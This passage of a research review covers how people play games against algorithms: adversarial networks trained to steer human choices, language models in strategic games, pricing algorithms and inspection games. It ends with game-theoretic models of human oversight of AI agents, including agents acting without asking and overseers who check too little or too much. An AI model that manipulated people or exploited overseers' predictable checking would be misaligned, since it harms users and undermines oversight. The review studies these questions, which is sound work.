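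People seldom played differently against these programs than against each other, and they didn't exploit the programs' gradual changes. They had more success against fictitious play, whose choices come in long runs.

In a game modelled on computer security, people scored lower against a learning program than against an equilibrium mix. In *Evaluating Models of Human Behavior in an Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, Gutierrez, Černý and colleagues had 304 people play as hackers for 50 rounds. In each round, players attacked one of five computers or passed. They gained points for attacking a real computer, lost points for attacking a decoy, and saw only their own result.

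| Defender | People's average score | Average from the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| Same two decoys every round | 612 | 750 |
| Equilibrium mix of decoys | 248 | about 447 |
| Adaptive program | 173 | changes from round to round |

The adaptive program had no model of the attacker. It estimated how often each decoy had caught someone and gave extra weight to those it had used less. Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that people find it hardest to learn against this defender, but the scores alone don't show whether people learned slowly or faced a stronger defence. The evidence about the equilibrium mix is clearer, because one computer was the best target throughout and people still earned only 55% of the average score from always attacking it.

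### Programs trained on people

The programs so far either had no information about people in general or followed a rule that imitated them. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used data about people to steer them. They first trained a neural network on records of ordinary play to predict people's next choices. They then trained a second program, the adversary, against this simulated person, so it could practise far more than it could have with real people. Finally, they tested the adversary on new volunteers.

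| Task | What the adversary controlled | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares, 100 times | Which squares held a reward in each round | 157 | Chose the target square 70% of the time, against 50% for even choice |
| Press a key at a common signal but not at a rare one, 350 times | When the rare signals appeared | 139 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with random timing |
| Invest with a partner over ten rounds | How much the partner repaid | 209, and 155 in a second version | The adversary earned more than a program that repaid at random |

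In the squares task, the adversary had to place exactly 25 rewards behind each square, so it couldn't reward the target more. It put rewards behind the target when the person was likely to choose it, and behind the other square when the person was unlikely to choose that one. Once people had settled on the target, occasional rewards were enough to keep most of them choosing it.

The adversary placed more of the rare signals late in the key-pressing task, when people generally make more errors. This raised errors by about 23%, even though the adversary had no information about how a particular person was responding.

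In the investment task, the person received 20 units a round and could send any part of them to the partner. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the partner chose what share to return. The adversary repaid generously at first, which encouraged larger investments, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. In the second version, Dezfouli and colleagues trained the adversary to equalise the two players' total earnings. It narrowed the gap compared with random repayment, so the method can also steer people towards a fair result.

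In *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 follow-up, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted much smaller networks to behaviour in the squares and key-pressing tasks, and calculated where a player's leaning would settle if the same event kept happening. In the squares task, the adversary changed how people responded when a choice earned nothing. The point where their leaning would settle moved from −0.24 to +1.11 in log-odds, equivalent to a move from a 44% to a 75% chance. The researchers found no significant change in how people responded to a reward. This pattern fits the adversary's tactic of rewarding the target only now and then, which works only if people stay after a choice that earns nothing.

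They also report that 36% of people resisted the adversary, and that people's initial leanings predicted how far they would move, with a correlation of −0.60. They propose using this to find vulnerable people in advance, and checking users' records for unnatural shifts. The correlation may be less informative than it looks, because if susceptibility means the change from a person's starting point, people who start low have more room to rise. A negative correlation would then appear even if the adversary moved everyone to about the same place.

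### Why a predictable player is exposed

In a zero-sum game, a player who departs from the equilibrium mix is no longer guaranteed the average payoff that the mix secures. Whether the player earns less depends on whether the opponent can forecast the departure and how sharply it responds. The equilibrium programs didn't respond to the students' habits at all, and the reinforcement programs responded too weakly to gain from them. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversaries had good forecasts and were trained to use them. Those forecasts drew on hundreds of other people's choices, as the forecasts for Hirasawa and colleagues' card players did.

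Playing unpredictably protects people only against opponents who profit by guessing their next choice. In the squares task, the adversary steered people through the rewards they were learning from. Someone who ignored the rewards and chose at random could not be steered, but also could not learn whether one square was better.

The effects are also specific to the learner. In simulations, the adversary trained on human data got a standard Q-learning program to choose the target only 55% of the time, and the one trained against Q-learning got the simulated person to choose it 58% of the time. An adversary could therefore become much less effective if people changed how they responded. The adversary trained on human data was already somewhat less effective with real volunteers, who chose the target 70% of the time, than with the simulated person, who chose it 76% of the time. None of these experiments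 lasted long enough to show whether people would adapt, or whether the adversary could keep up if they did.

The stakes were also small. People earned one cent for each reward in the squares task. Each square had 25 rewards behind it, so someone who always chose the target earned 25 cents, the same as someone choosing at random could expect. The result shows that the program could steer people when going along cost them almost nothing, but not that it could make them act against a strong interest. In the investment task people did lose by trusting the adversary, but each unit was again worth only a cent.

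Most of the players who faced learning or trained programs also didn't know what their opponent was doing. Better information might protect people, but that probably depends on the kind of information. Brockbank and Vul's players knew that they faced a fixed strategy but still couldn't work out the more complex ones in 300 rounds. The asset traders, who knew exactly which strategy the programs followed, made prices much more accurate. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but they suggest that knowing an opponent's rule helps more than knowing only that it follows one.

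## How do people play against language models and pricing algorithms?

People who play against a language model have to rely on their own expectations of how it will behave, because an experimenter can't write down the rule behind its choices as they can for a fictitious-play program. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, measured these expectations with the guessing game in which the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

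### What people expect from a language model

The 72 students played in groups of three for a £3 prize. Each student guessed against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude, with no feedback in between. The average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models. Half of the students guessed lower against the models, by 18 points on average, while 38% guessed higher, by 7 points. The number who chose 0, the equilibrium, rose from 3 against people to 11 against the models.

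Six of those 11 students said that a model could reason its way to 0. Four others expected the models to cooperate, so that everyone would choose the same number and split the prize. Students who had reasoned well strategically in other tasks were more likely to choose 0 against the models, but the paper gives their number as 12 in one place and 17 in another, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

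Practice may explain part of the shift, because every student faced the models last. In one of the four sessions, students played the three-player game against people before any other version. Excluding that session shrank the gap between the averages to 4 points, which was no longer statistically significant.

The students also overestimated their opponents. ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 both guessed 50, so any guess below 50 would have won. For example, if a student guesses 0, the target is 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Overestimating the models therefore did not hurt the students' chances of winning. Their expectations would be more accurate for later models. Alekseenko and colleagues, whose 2025 results Teo (2026) cites in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that models guessed about 18, compared with 37 for people.

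### Do language models play the equilibrium?

To play a mixed equilibrium, a player has to find the right probabilities and then choose at random with those probabilities. Foster tested the two steps separately in Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning.

When the models reasoned before answering as Row in ordinary matching pennies, each chose whichever action the prompt listed first in at least 96% of its replies. Foster listed each action first in half of the prompts, so each model chose Top about half the time, as in equilibrium, without mixing. The models did not mix when the prize for Top was higher either. In all 28 replies to these versions that Foster read from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the model worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then gave reasons for picking a single action.

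The models also failed at the second step. When Foster told them to choose one letter with, say, a one-third probability, they almost always chose the more likely letter if they reasoned first. But when they were shown their earlier choices and told to choose each letter with equal probability, five of the six models switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, which would make them easy to beat in matching pennies.

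A random-number tool largely fixed the second problem, cutting the average gap between the prescribed and actual probabilities from between 15 and 19 percentage points to 3 or less. But in the game, some models mostly stopped using the tool when Row's prize rose. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions in the ordinary game but only 7% in the versions with a higher prize. Even with the tool available, an opponent who knew a model's habits could earn 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. Against Haiku and Luna, the gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Foster's models received one-off prompts and had no human opponent, so these figures estimate what a person could gain but don't show that people would find the habits.

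Teo looked at repeated play instead, using Qwen 2.5 models with half a billion to 32 billion parameters. The models played a ten-round public goods game, in which people typically contribute about half of their money at first and less as the rounds pass. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size. They contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but didn't cut their contributions in a round that the prompt identified as the last.

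Teo concludes that a model retrieves a depth of reasoning that suits the type of game and keeps it throughout, which makes it a fixed level-k player. That may be true of Qwen 2.5, but Teo cites a 2026 comparison of 25 models by Affonso in which models did switch to defection in the last round. Teo's paper is a working draft and covers only one family of models.

### Coordinating with a language model

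In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B play 1,224 two-by-two games of ten rounds each. GPT-4 scored highest overall, earning 99% of the maximum score in games where both players wanted the same outcome, but only about 80% in games where they wanted to coordinate on different outcomes.

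In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 played against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated from then on. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection, which is not necessarily a mistake in a game with a known last round. When the researchers told GPT-4 that other players sometimes make mistakes, it started cooperating again.

GPT-4 failed more clearly in battle of the sexes. Players earned 10 and 7 if they agreed on one option, 7 and 10 if they agreed on the other, and nothing if they disagreed. Akata and colleagues wrote a program that alternated between the options, as people often do. GPT-4 chose its preferred option every time and earned 50 points over ten rounds, instead of the 85 it would have earned by alternating in step with the program.

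When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the program's move before each round, its predictions were right from the fifth round onwards, but like many people, it did not act on them. It coordinated better when asked to predict its partner's move before choosing its own. The researchers then had people play both games with GPT-4, with and without this step. With the prediction step, people and GPT-4 coordinated and cooperated more successfully, and people more often believed that their partner was human.

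These results may not hold for other models. *FAIRGAME* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to perfect coordination by the end of a repeated battle of the sexes game, while Llama 3.1 405B remained mostly uncoordinated. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes 100-round games in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated at least as much as a typical person, unlike GPT-4, which was unforgiving. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced GPT-4 and Claude 2 several times, so the experiments are more useful for learning how to test a model than for predicting how current ones play.

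None of these experiments shows a person and a language model converging on an equilibrium. Barak and Costa-Gomes had students play a guessing game against the models once, Akata and colleagues' games lasted ten rounds, and Foster and Teo had no human players. Experiments with pricing algorithms last longer, but the algorithms stopped learning before people played against them.

### Pricing against an algorithm

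*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) and *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) use the same market. Two firms with no costs each choose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Sixty computerised buyers each buy one unit from the cheaper firm if its price is 4 or less. If the prices are equal, the firms split the buyers evenly.

In a single round, the firms are in equilibrium if both charge 0, 1 or 2. With a 95% chance of another round after each one, they can also sustain a price of 4, which gives them the highest joint profit. Economists call it tacit collusion when firms keep prices high in this way without an agreement.

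Werner trained Q-learning programs against each other and chose one that had learned win-stay-lose-shift. This algorithm charges 4 if both firms charged 4 in the previous round, or if both charged 1. Otherwise it charges 1. If a person playing against it always charges 4, each firm earns 120 a round, from 30 buyers paying 4 each. If the person charges 3, all 60 buyers choose the person's firm, which earns 180 while the algorithm earns nothing. The algorithm charges 1 in the next round. If the person also charges 1, both earn 30, and the algorithm goes back to 4. Repeating this two-round cycle earns the person an average of 105 a round, 15 less than always charging 4. The algorithm's average falls from 120 to 15.

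Werner assigned people and algorithms to markets with two or three firms, and people knew which competitors were algorithms. Each person played three matches of 25, 17 and 11 rounds. The table shows the average market price, where the market price is the lowest price any firm in the market set. The prices for markets without people come from simulations.

| | No algorithms | One algorithm | Two algorithms | Three algorithms |
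|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms | 2.48 | 2.61 | 3.97 | – |
| Three firms | 1.86 | 1.32 | 2.48 | 2.26 |

In two-firm markets, replacing both people with algorithms clearly raised prices, while replacing one raised them from 2.48 to 2.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. In three-firm markets, a single algorithm seems to have lowered prices, because the two people had to coordinate with each other as well as with the algorithm.

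These markets also test whether people find the best response to a fixed rule. In a two-firm market, the best response is to charge 4 every time. Werner estimates that 61% of people did so by the last match, while 29% used the two-round cycle. With two algorithms and one person, the cycle is the best response. It earns the person 180 and then 20, an average of 100 a round, compared with 80 for charging 4 every time. The estimated share of people using the cycle was still 29%, and 48% always charged 4, so most people did not play the best response, though the estimates are imprecise.

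### When people decide whether to use the algorithm

Normann and colleagues had 300 participants play five matches, each with a new partner. One group set its own prices. A second could hand over pricing to Werner's algorithm for a whole match. A third could adopt the algorithm as an adviser that suggested a price every round, which participants were free to override. Everyone practised against the algorithm first, and the second and third groups also saw how much it had earned in Werner's experiment.

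On average, 53% of participants used the algorithm when they had to commit to it, and 82% used it when they could override it. The rates in individual matches ranged from 45% to 86% and fell over time in both groups. The next table shows the average market price.

| | First match | Fifth match | All matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 2.52 | 3.12 | 2.77 |
| Full delegation available | 3.16 | 2.72 | 2.95 |
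| Advice with override available | 2.09 | 2.22 | 2.21 |

By the fifth match, both groups with access to the algorithm had lower prices than the people-only group. But over all five matches, prices were significantly lower only in the group that could override the algorithm. The reversal happened partly because the people-only group learned to keep prices high.

The two experiments agree more than their headline results suggest. In both, the price was 4 or very close to it when both firms used the algorithm and nobody could override it. When only one firm delegated, the firms' joint profits in Normann and colleagues' experiment imply an average price of about 2.5, close to Werner's 2.61. The headline results differ mainly because Werner decided who used the algorithm, while Normann and colleagues' participants could refuse it, stop using it or ignore its advice.

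### Leaving, undercutting and overriding

After the first match, both firms delegated fully in only about a quarter of the markets where they could. The next table shows a firm's average earnings per round, depending on its own choice and its competitor's.

| | Competitor delegates | Competitor sets its own prices |
|---|---|---|
| **Delegates** | 120 | 57 |
| **Sets its own prices** | 95 | 50 |

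On average, delegating earned more whatever the competitor did, yet people delegated less and less. A likely reason is how competitors treated them when only they had delegated. In 44 of these 127 markets, the competitor used the undercutting cycle, and only 27% of competitors consistently charged 4. Delegators who faced the cycle earned 21 a round, while those who did not earned 90. The algorithm was easy to recognise. When asked after a match, participants put the chance that their competitor had delegated at 81% when it had and 38% when it had not.

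Practice and instructions had shown the undercutters that cooperating paid more, so Normann and colleagues think they wanted to beat their competitors even at a cost to themselves. Some of them may instead have misjudged the payoffs. The cycle earns only 15 less per round than always charging 4, and it earns 180 in every second round. Werner's result fits this explanation, since people used the cycle about as often when it cost them money as when it was profitable.

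People who declined to delegate also did badly against each other. When neither firm delegated, each earned 50 a round, which implies an average price of about 1.7, well below the 2.77 of the people-only group. Those who turned down the algorithm may already have been more competitive. They also often started a match by testing whether the competitor had delegated, which could prevent the two firms from keeping prices high.

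In the advice group, both firms often used the algorithm, but they did not follow it closely enough to keep prices high. When it recommended 4, participants followed the advice 50% to 79% of the time, depending on the match, and those who didn't mostly charged less. When it recommended 1, they charged more in 32% to 43% of cases. Charging more usually prolonged a price war, even if it was meant to end one, because the algorithm recommends 4 again only after both firms have charged the same price, either 1 or 4. If one firm moves up to 3 while the other stays at 1, the algorithm recommends 1 again. Some price wars lasted 21 rounds. When both firms took the algorithm's advice, they earned 69 a round each, compared with 120 when both had delegated fully.

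## Do inspectors and the people they inspect reach the predicted equilibrium?

An inspector and the person they inspect have few shared interests, unlike two firms that can both gain by keeping prices high. In an inspection game, one side chooses whether to pay for a check and the other chooses whether to break the rules. Economists use it to study tax audits, policing and employers who monitor their staff. The inspector wants to check only when the other player breaks the rules, and the other player wants to break them only when nobody checks. The only equilibrium is therefore mixed, as in matching pennies.

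### The paradox of penalties

Suppose a check costs the inspector c and prevents a loss of L if there is a violation. A violator gains G if the inspector doesn't check and loses P if the inspector does. Here is the game for c = 1, L = 5 and G = 2, with the inspector's payoff first in each cell.

| | Violate | Comply |
|---|---|---|
| **Check** | −1, −P | −1, 0 |
| **Don't check** | −5, 2 | 0, 0 |

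Let v be the probability of a violation and q the probability of a check. The inspector loses c by checking and an average of vL by not checking, so these losses are equal when v = c/L. The other player earns an average of (1 − q)G − qP from a violation and nothing from complying, so these options are equal when q = G/(G + P).

With these numbers, violations occur 20% of the time whatever the penalty P is. Raising P from 2 to 8 only reduces how often the inspector checks, from 50% of the time to 20%.

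This result is known as the paradox of penalties because most people expect harsher punishment to mean less crime. Gary Becker's economic model of crime (1968) predicts the same, but it takes the chance of detection as given. George Tsebelis argued in 1989 that police and other inspectors choose how often to check based on how much crime there is. If violations fell below 20% in the example, checks would cost more than they saved, inspectors would cut back, and violating would become worthwhile again. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this a strategic incentive effect, in which each side's incentives change only the other side's behaviour.

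The higher penalty doesn't help the inspector either. Unchecked violations rise from 10% of rounds to 16%, and the extra losses cancel out the savings on checks, so the inspector's average cost is 1 a round with either penalty. Cutting the cost of a check, c, from 1 to 0.5 would reduce the equilibrium violation rate from 20% to 10%.

The own-payoff effect is a reason to doubt the paradox, because it implies that people violate less when the penalty is higher. In this example, quantal response equilibrium with a precision of 1 predicts that raising P from 2 to 8 lowers violations from 34% to 12% and checks from 67% to 40%.

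### Theft in the laboratory

*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) introduced an experimental design to test the paradox. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports two experiments on theft with 196 people in Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a knowledge quiz. Half then became inspectors and half potential thieves, and kept those roles for 30 rounds.

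In each round, participants were placed in new groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors. The potential thieves could steal from each other, and each theft gained the thief 5 points and lost the victim 10. Each inspector could spend 5 points to check one of them, and received 10 if that person had stolen. A thief who was caught lost 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. One experiment started with the low penalty and the other with the high one.

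In equilibrium, potential thieves steal 50% of the time under both penalties. Thieves keep the 5 points even when caught, so a caught thief's net loss is 1 point under the low penalty and 20 under the high one. The predicted inspection rate is therefore 83% under the low penalty and 20% under the high one. The next table compares these predictions with estimates from *Crime and Punishment* (Rauhut 2006), a set of slides on the same experiments. The estimates cover the sessions that began with the high penalty.

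| | Low penalty: equilibrium | Low penalty: estimate | High penalty: equilibrium | High penalty: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 50% | 69% | 50% | 48% |
| Checks | 83% | 58% | 20% | 43% |

The higher penalty reduced theft by 21 percentage points, though equilibrium predicts no change. It reduced checks by 15 points, compared with a predicted 63. Inspectors checked less than predicted under the low penalty and more than predicted under the high one.

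Inspectors lost more from these errors under the low penalty than under the high one. At the estimated theft rates, a check earned about 2 points on average under the low penalty, so inspectors who skipped checks gave up money. Under the high penalty, inspectors checked more often than in equilibrium, but each check lost only about 0.2 points on average. Inspectors' points were also worth only 2 euro cents each, compared with 10 cents for the thieves, so they had little reason to adjust.

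The thieves' mistake lost them more points. At the estimated check rates, a theft earned 1.5 points on average under the low penalty and lost almost 6 under the high one, yet people still stole about half the time.

Rauhut and Junker compared these results with simulated agents that made errors either in reading their opponents' behaviour or in choosing a response. They concluded that people make both kinds of error, and that punishment deters crime because of these limits on people's rationality. Part of the explanation is that thieves respond to their own penalty, while inspectors, whose payoffs did not depend on the penalty, had to learn from the thefts they found.

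### Fines and bonuses

The paradox holds only if the penalty doesn't change the inspector's payoffs. If a violator pays a fine F to the inspector, a successful check is worth L + F, and the equilibrium violation rate becomes c/(L + F). In the example, a fine of 5 would halve violations to 10%. If the inspector instead has to pay a bonus B to everyone who passes a check, checking becomes more expensive and the rate rises to (c + B)/(L + B). A bonus of 1 would raise violations from 20% to 33%.

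In *Encouraging Compliance*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) tested both predictions with games in which employers could inspect and workers could work or shirk. They paired people at random over multiple rounds. Fines reduced shirking, as predicted, but bonuses had a much weaker effect than the theory implies.

*Bankers, beware*, a 2011 briefing from the Nottingham School of Economics, reports that fines cut shirking almost in half in the experiments, which involved more than 100 volunteers. With bonuses, employers inspected less often and workers shirked slightly more. Employers and workers together earned almost 19% more with fines than with bonuses, although workers earned less with fines than with neither fines nor bonuses.

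The own-payoff effect can explain this difference between the two policies. A fine makes shirking less attractive to the worker and checking more attractive to the employer, and both changes reduce shirking. A bonus makes working more attractive to the worker but checking less attractive to the employer, and these changes largely offset each other.

### Seventy rounds with the same partner

In *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (2015), Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues put people at the University of Nottingham in fixed pairs for at least 70 rounds. The table shows the employer's payoff first.

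| | Work | Shirk |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspect** | 30, 20 | 10, 15 |
| **Don't inspect** | 45, 20 | 5, 35 |

In the equilibrium of a single round, the employer inspects 75% of the time and the employee shirks 75% of the time. Some employers could spend up to 5 points after each round to punish or reward the employee. Each point took 3 points from the employee or gave the employee 3. In some treatments they could do this only after an inspection, and in others after any round. An employer who cared only about money in the current round would never spend these points, so the prediction stays at 75% for both sides.

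| What the employer could do | Inspections | Shirking |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium of a single round | 75% | 75% |
| Inspect only | 70% | 46% |
| Punish, after an inspection | 56% | 29% |
| Punish, at any time | 55% | 29% |
| Reward, after an inspection | 76% | 29% |
| Reward, at any time | 32% | 15% |
| Punish or reward, after an inspection | 66% | 31% |
| Punish or reward, at any time | 20% | 11% |

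Employees shirked far less than equilibrium predicts, even when employers could inspect but not reward or punish. This may be partly because fixed partners can sustain outcomes that strangers can't. For example, an employer can stop inspecting as long as the employee shirks only now and then. But pairs without rewards or punishments earned only 43 points a round between them, compared with 35 in the single-round equilibrium and 65 in the best joint outcome, where the employee works and the employer never inspects.

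Punishment seems to have reduced shirking mainly as a threat. Employees who shirked and received the maximum punishment shirked again in the next round 29% to 52% of the time, depending on the treatment, compared with 38% to 50% for those who went unpunished. Rewards reduced shirking when employers actually paid them. When employers could give rewards at any time and did not inspect, employees who had worked and received the maximum reward shirked in the next round 2% of the time, compared with 32% if they received nothing.

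The low inspection rates with unrestricted rewards depend on employers learning from their payoffs whether the employee had worked, even when they hadn't inspected. They needed an inspection only to withhold the wage. Many real inspectors don't get this information without inspecting. A tax authority that skips an audit doesn't learn whether the return was honest, so it can't reward honesty without checking.

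### Does the wrong amount of checking correct itself?

In the Nottingham experiment, employers' tendency to inspect less often than equilibrium predicts faded. Employers who could only inspect did so more often as the rounds went on, and their rate levelled off at about 75% in the last third of the session.

Employers' inspection rate matched the equilibrium, but it was not a best response to how often employees actually shirked. Inspecting and not inspecting earn the employer the same when employees shirk 75% of the time. At the observed rate of 46%, inspecting earned 5.8 points a round less. Employers therefore inspected too often, and did so increasingly as the session continued, while shirking stayed roughly constant. In a fixed pair, though, frequent inspections may be worth the lost points if they discourage future shirking.

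The Leipzig experiments give less information about trends, because each penalty lasted only 15 rounds. In the sessions that began with the low penalty, Rauhut estimated that checks rose by about 10 percentage points over 15 rounds and theft by about 19. In the other sessions, neither changed significantly. A rise in checks reduces under-checking when the penalty is low, but increases over-checking when it is high. These estimates show no sign that over-checking fades.

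Some evolutionary models predict that neither error will disappear. In replicator dynamics, the actions that earn more become more common in each population, at a rate that depends on how much more they earn:

dv/dt = v(1 − v)[G − (G + P)q]

dq/dt = q(1 − q)[Lv − c]

When checks are common, violations fall. Checks then stop paying for themselves and become rarer, which makes violations profitable again. As v and q change, the following quantity stays constant:

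c ln v + (L − c) ln(1 − v) + G ln q + P ln(1 − q)

The two populations therefore repeat the same loop forever, with too many checks at some times and too few at others. Their averages over a full loop equal the equilibrium probabilities.

This prediction depends on how people learn, and small changes to the replicator model can turn its loops into spirals that shrink or grow. The steady average shirking rate in Nottingham doesn't rule out loops within individual pairs.

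### People and language models as the employee

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, replaced the inspector, here an employer, with a program. Sixty-seven people played the employee for 150 rounds and believed the employer was a real person. The program used a learning model fitted to earlier human play. It tracked how often the employee worked, took account of how its own choices shaped the employee's expectations, and added some randomness.

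Employees earned a fixed amount for working. Shirking paid twice as much if the employer didn't inspect and nothing if the employer did. In equilibrium, employees work half the time. The researchers also gave the game to language models, which played the same number of rounds. Some of the models had to predict the employer's choice in each round before making their own. In the next table, a payoff of 1 means earning the most possible in every round, so someone who always worked would earn 0.5.

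| Employee | Worked | Switched from previous choice | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34% | 46% | 0.545 |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 53% | 0.533 |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 47% | 70% | 0.556 |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | 40% | 39% | 0.502 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, predicting first | 23% | 22% | 0.448 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 4% | 0.371 |
| DeepSeek | 1% | 0.4% | 0.359 |

People playing against the program shirked more than in equilibrium, whereas the Nottingham employees shirked less, so people don't always comply more than theory predicts. The extra shirking paid off slightly. Judging from the payoffs, the program failed to inspect in about 57% of the rounds in which people shirked. The program did much better against GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek when the models didn't predict first. In that case, the models shirked almost every time, and the program inspected in nearly two-thirds of the rounds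 in which they shirked.

GPT-5 and the version of GPT-4.1 that predicted the employer's choice before making its own earned about as much as people, with no statistically significant difference. All the other models earned significantly less. Making a prediction helped every model tested with and without it, even when the predictions were poor. Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choices better than chance. DeepSeek did no better than chance, and Gemini did worse than chance.

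The researchers fitted several learning models to each group's choices to find out who was tracking the inspector. For people and GPT-5, the best fit was a model in which the employee estimates the chance of an inspection and also considers how the employer will react to the employee's own choices. People with a higher estimated weight on the employer's reactions switched more and earned more.

However, the evidence that players were tracking the employer is much weaker for people than for GPT-5. On average, the winning model gave each human choice only about 0.6% more probability than a comparison model in which each player works at a fixed personal rate and never reacts to anything. For GPT-5, the improvement was about 8%. A person's fixed tendency to work or shirk therefore predicted their choices almost as well as a model of strategic reasoning did.

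People were also at a disadvantage because they had four seconds to choose and had to remember earlier rounds. The language models had no time limit, and each prompt listed the last ten rounds. People varied a great deal in ability, while copies of the same model behaved almost identically, so 100 runs of GPT-5 give little evidence about how other models would play.

The researchers also had people and models play rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned zero, one or two steps ahead. People earned somewhat less as the programs reasoned further ahead, and they did not adapt reliably to the two-step program. GPT-5 adapted to all three programs, earned more than people overall, and did better against the one-step and two-step programs than against the zero-step program.

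## What do these results imply for people overseeing adaptive AI systems?

An overseer is a person who decides whether to check, approve or stop what an AI system does, and who faces the Leipzig inspectors' choice many times a day. Theorists have begun to model this choice as a game and to specify what an overseer has to know and do, so we can compare each requirement with how people behaved in the laboratory.

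### Three models of oversight

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, add a simple layer of control around an AI agent. At each step, the agent chooses whether to play (act on its own) or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | The AI's action goes ahead | The AI's action goes ahead |
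| **AI asks** | The AI's action goes ahead | The human can replace the action or shut the AI down |

The human can't stop an agent that acts without asking. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study what would lead an agent to defer voluntarily. In their main version, both players get the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. They prove that if the two can avoid every unsafe action, some pair of strategies does so with the least possible oversight. Neither player alone can then reduce the oversight penalties without letting unsafe actions through.

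The human in this model has to share the agent's goals and learn when it will ask. To test the idea, Overman and Bayati trained two language models, one of them standing in for the human, on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. At risky steps, the agent asked 99.4% of the time and the stand-in oversaw 99.8% of the time. At safe steps, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%. Two language models can learn to coordinate this way, but Overman and Bayati leave tests with human overseers to future work.

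Their model also assumes that the human knows as much as the agent does. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) drops that assumption. In its example, a warehouse robot's sensors detect a partly collapsed shelf bracket that the floor operator can't see. Fetching the item is worth 430 if the rack is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and trusts the robot. Asking for oversight would lower the payoff by 100 and wouldn't change her decision, so the robot goes ahead and the stack falls.

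If both sides understood that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, the request alone would be enough for the operator to stop it. Without that shared understanding, she oversees only if she already thinks a hazard is more than 34% likely. Repetition can correct her beliefs, but only if she sees the outcome of each action and updates by Bayes' rule. In the example, 90% of fetches from a damaged rack end in a dropped or toppled load and none from a sound rack do, so one accident is enough to show her that the rack is damaged.

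The approach in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) requires much less of people. A solver model writes answers and an auditor model decides whether to check them, in a setup similar to an inspection game. In the mixed equilibrium, the audit rate equals the solver's gain from a persuasive wrong answer, divided by the gap between its reward for a good answer and its penalty for a bad one that the auditor catches. A harsher penalty therefore reduces audits but leaves the share of wrong answers unchanged, as in the paradox of penalties.

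Agarwal and colleagues note that learning models won't in general settle at this equilibrium, so they judge a reward scheme by what the models do after training under it. Their controller picks one of eight schemes, trains both models, scores the results and picks again. On programming problems, the share of responses containing wrong code fell from 62% to 29% with the controller and stayed at about 60% under fixed schemes. Each figure comes from a single training run. On a separate benchmark, the solver also declined to answer much more often. The only human in their setup decides how much each outcome is worth.

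### Comparing the assumptions with the laboratory

Equilibrium predictions assume that an overseer knows how often the system breaks the rules. Nyarko and Schotter's students made inaccurate forecasts of their opponents' moves, and these forecasts swung widely, probably in part because the students reacted to the last move. An overseer who does the same would check too little after a quiet stretch and too much after an incident. Quiet stretches are common even when a system does break rules. If it breaks a rule in 5% of its actions, an overseer who checks 20 actions will find nothing wrong 36% of the time. The evidence that beliefs swing is good, but it is only moderate evidence about rare violations, because the students were forecasting actions that came up about half the time.

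Overseers would also have to choose the best response to what they believe. Inspectors in the Leipzig experiment checked too little when the equilibrium rate was high and too much when it was low, and employers in the Nottingham experiment kept inspecting even though it earned them less. These results suggest that an overseer would check too often where strong penalties make the equilibrium checking rate low. I would trust this prediction only where violations are frequent enough for people to learn from them, as they were in both experiments.

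Attitudes to losses could distort the response too. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) simulated this by replacing the human with programs that followed prospect theory, a model in which people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains and overweight small probabilities. With the usual parameters, a 1% chance of a loss is weighted like a 4% chance, which would push an overseer towards checking.

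In simulated matching pennies, some of these programs chose one action 90% of the time, yet the two sides' rewards stayed about even. When one payoff was raised, where play ended depended on which programs played each other. No people took part, and Waldner and colleagues say they aren't offering a predictive model of how people behave with AI. The simulations work out the consequences of a theory whose weights describe people who have read the odds, and an overseer usually hasn't read them.

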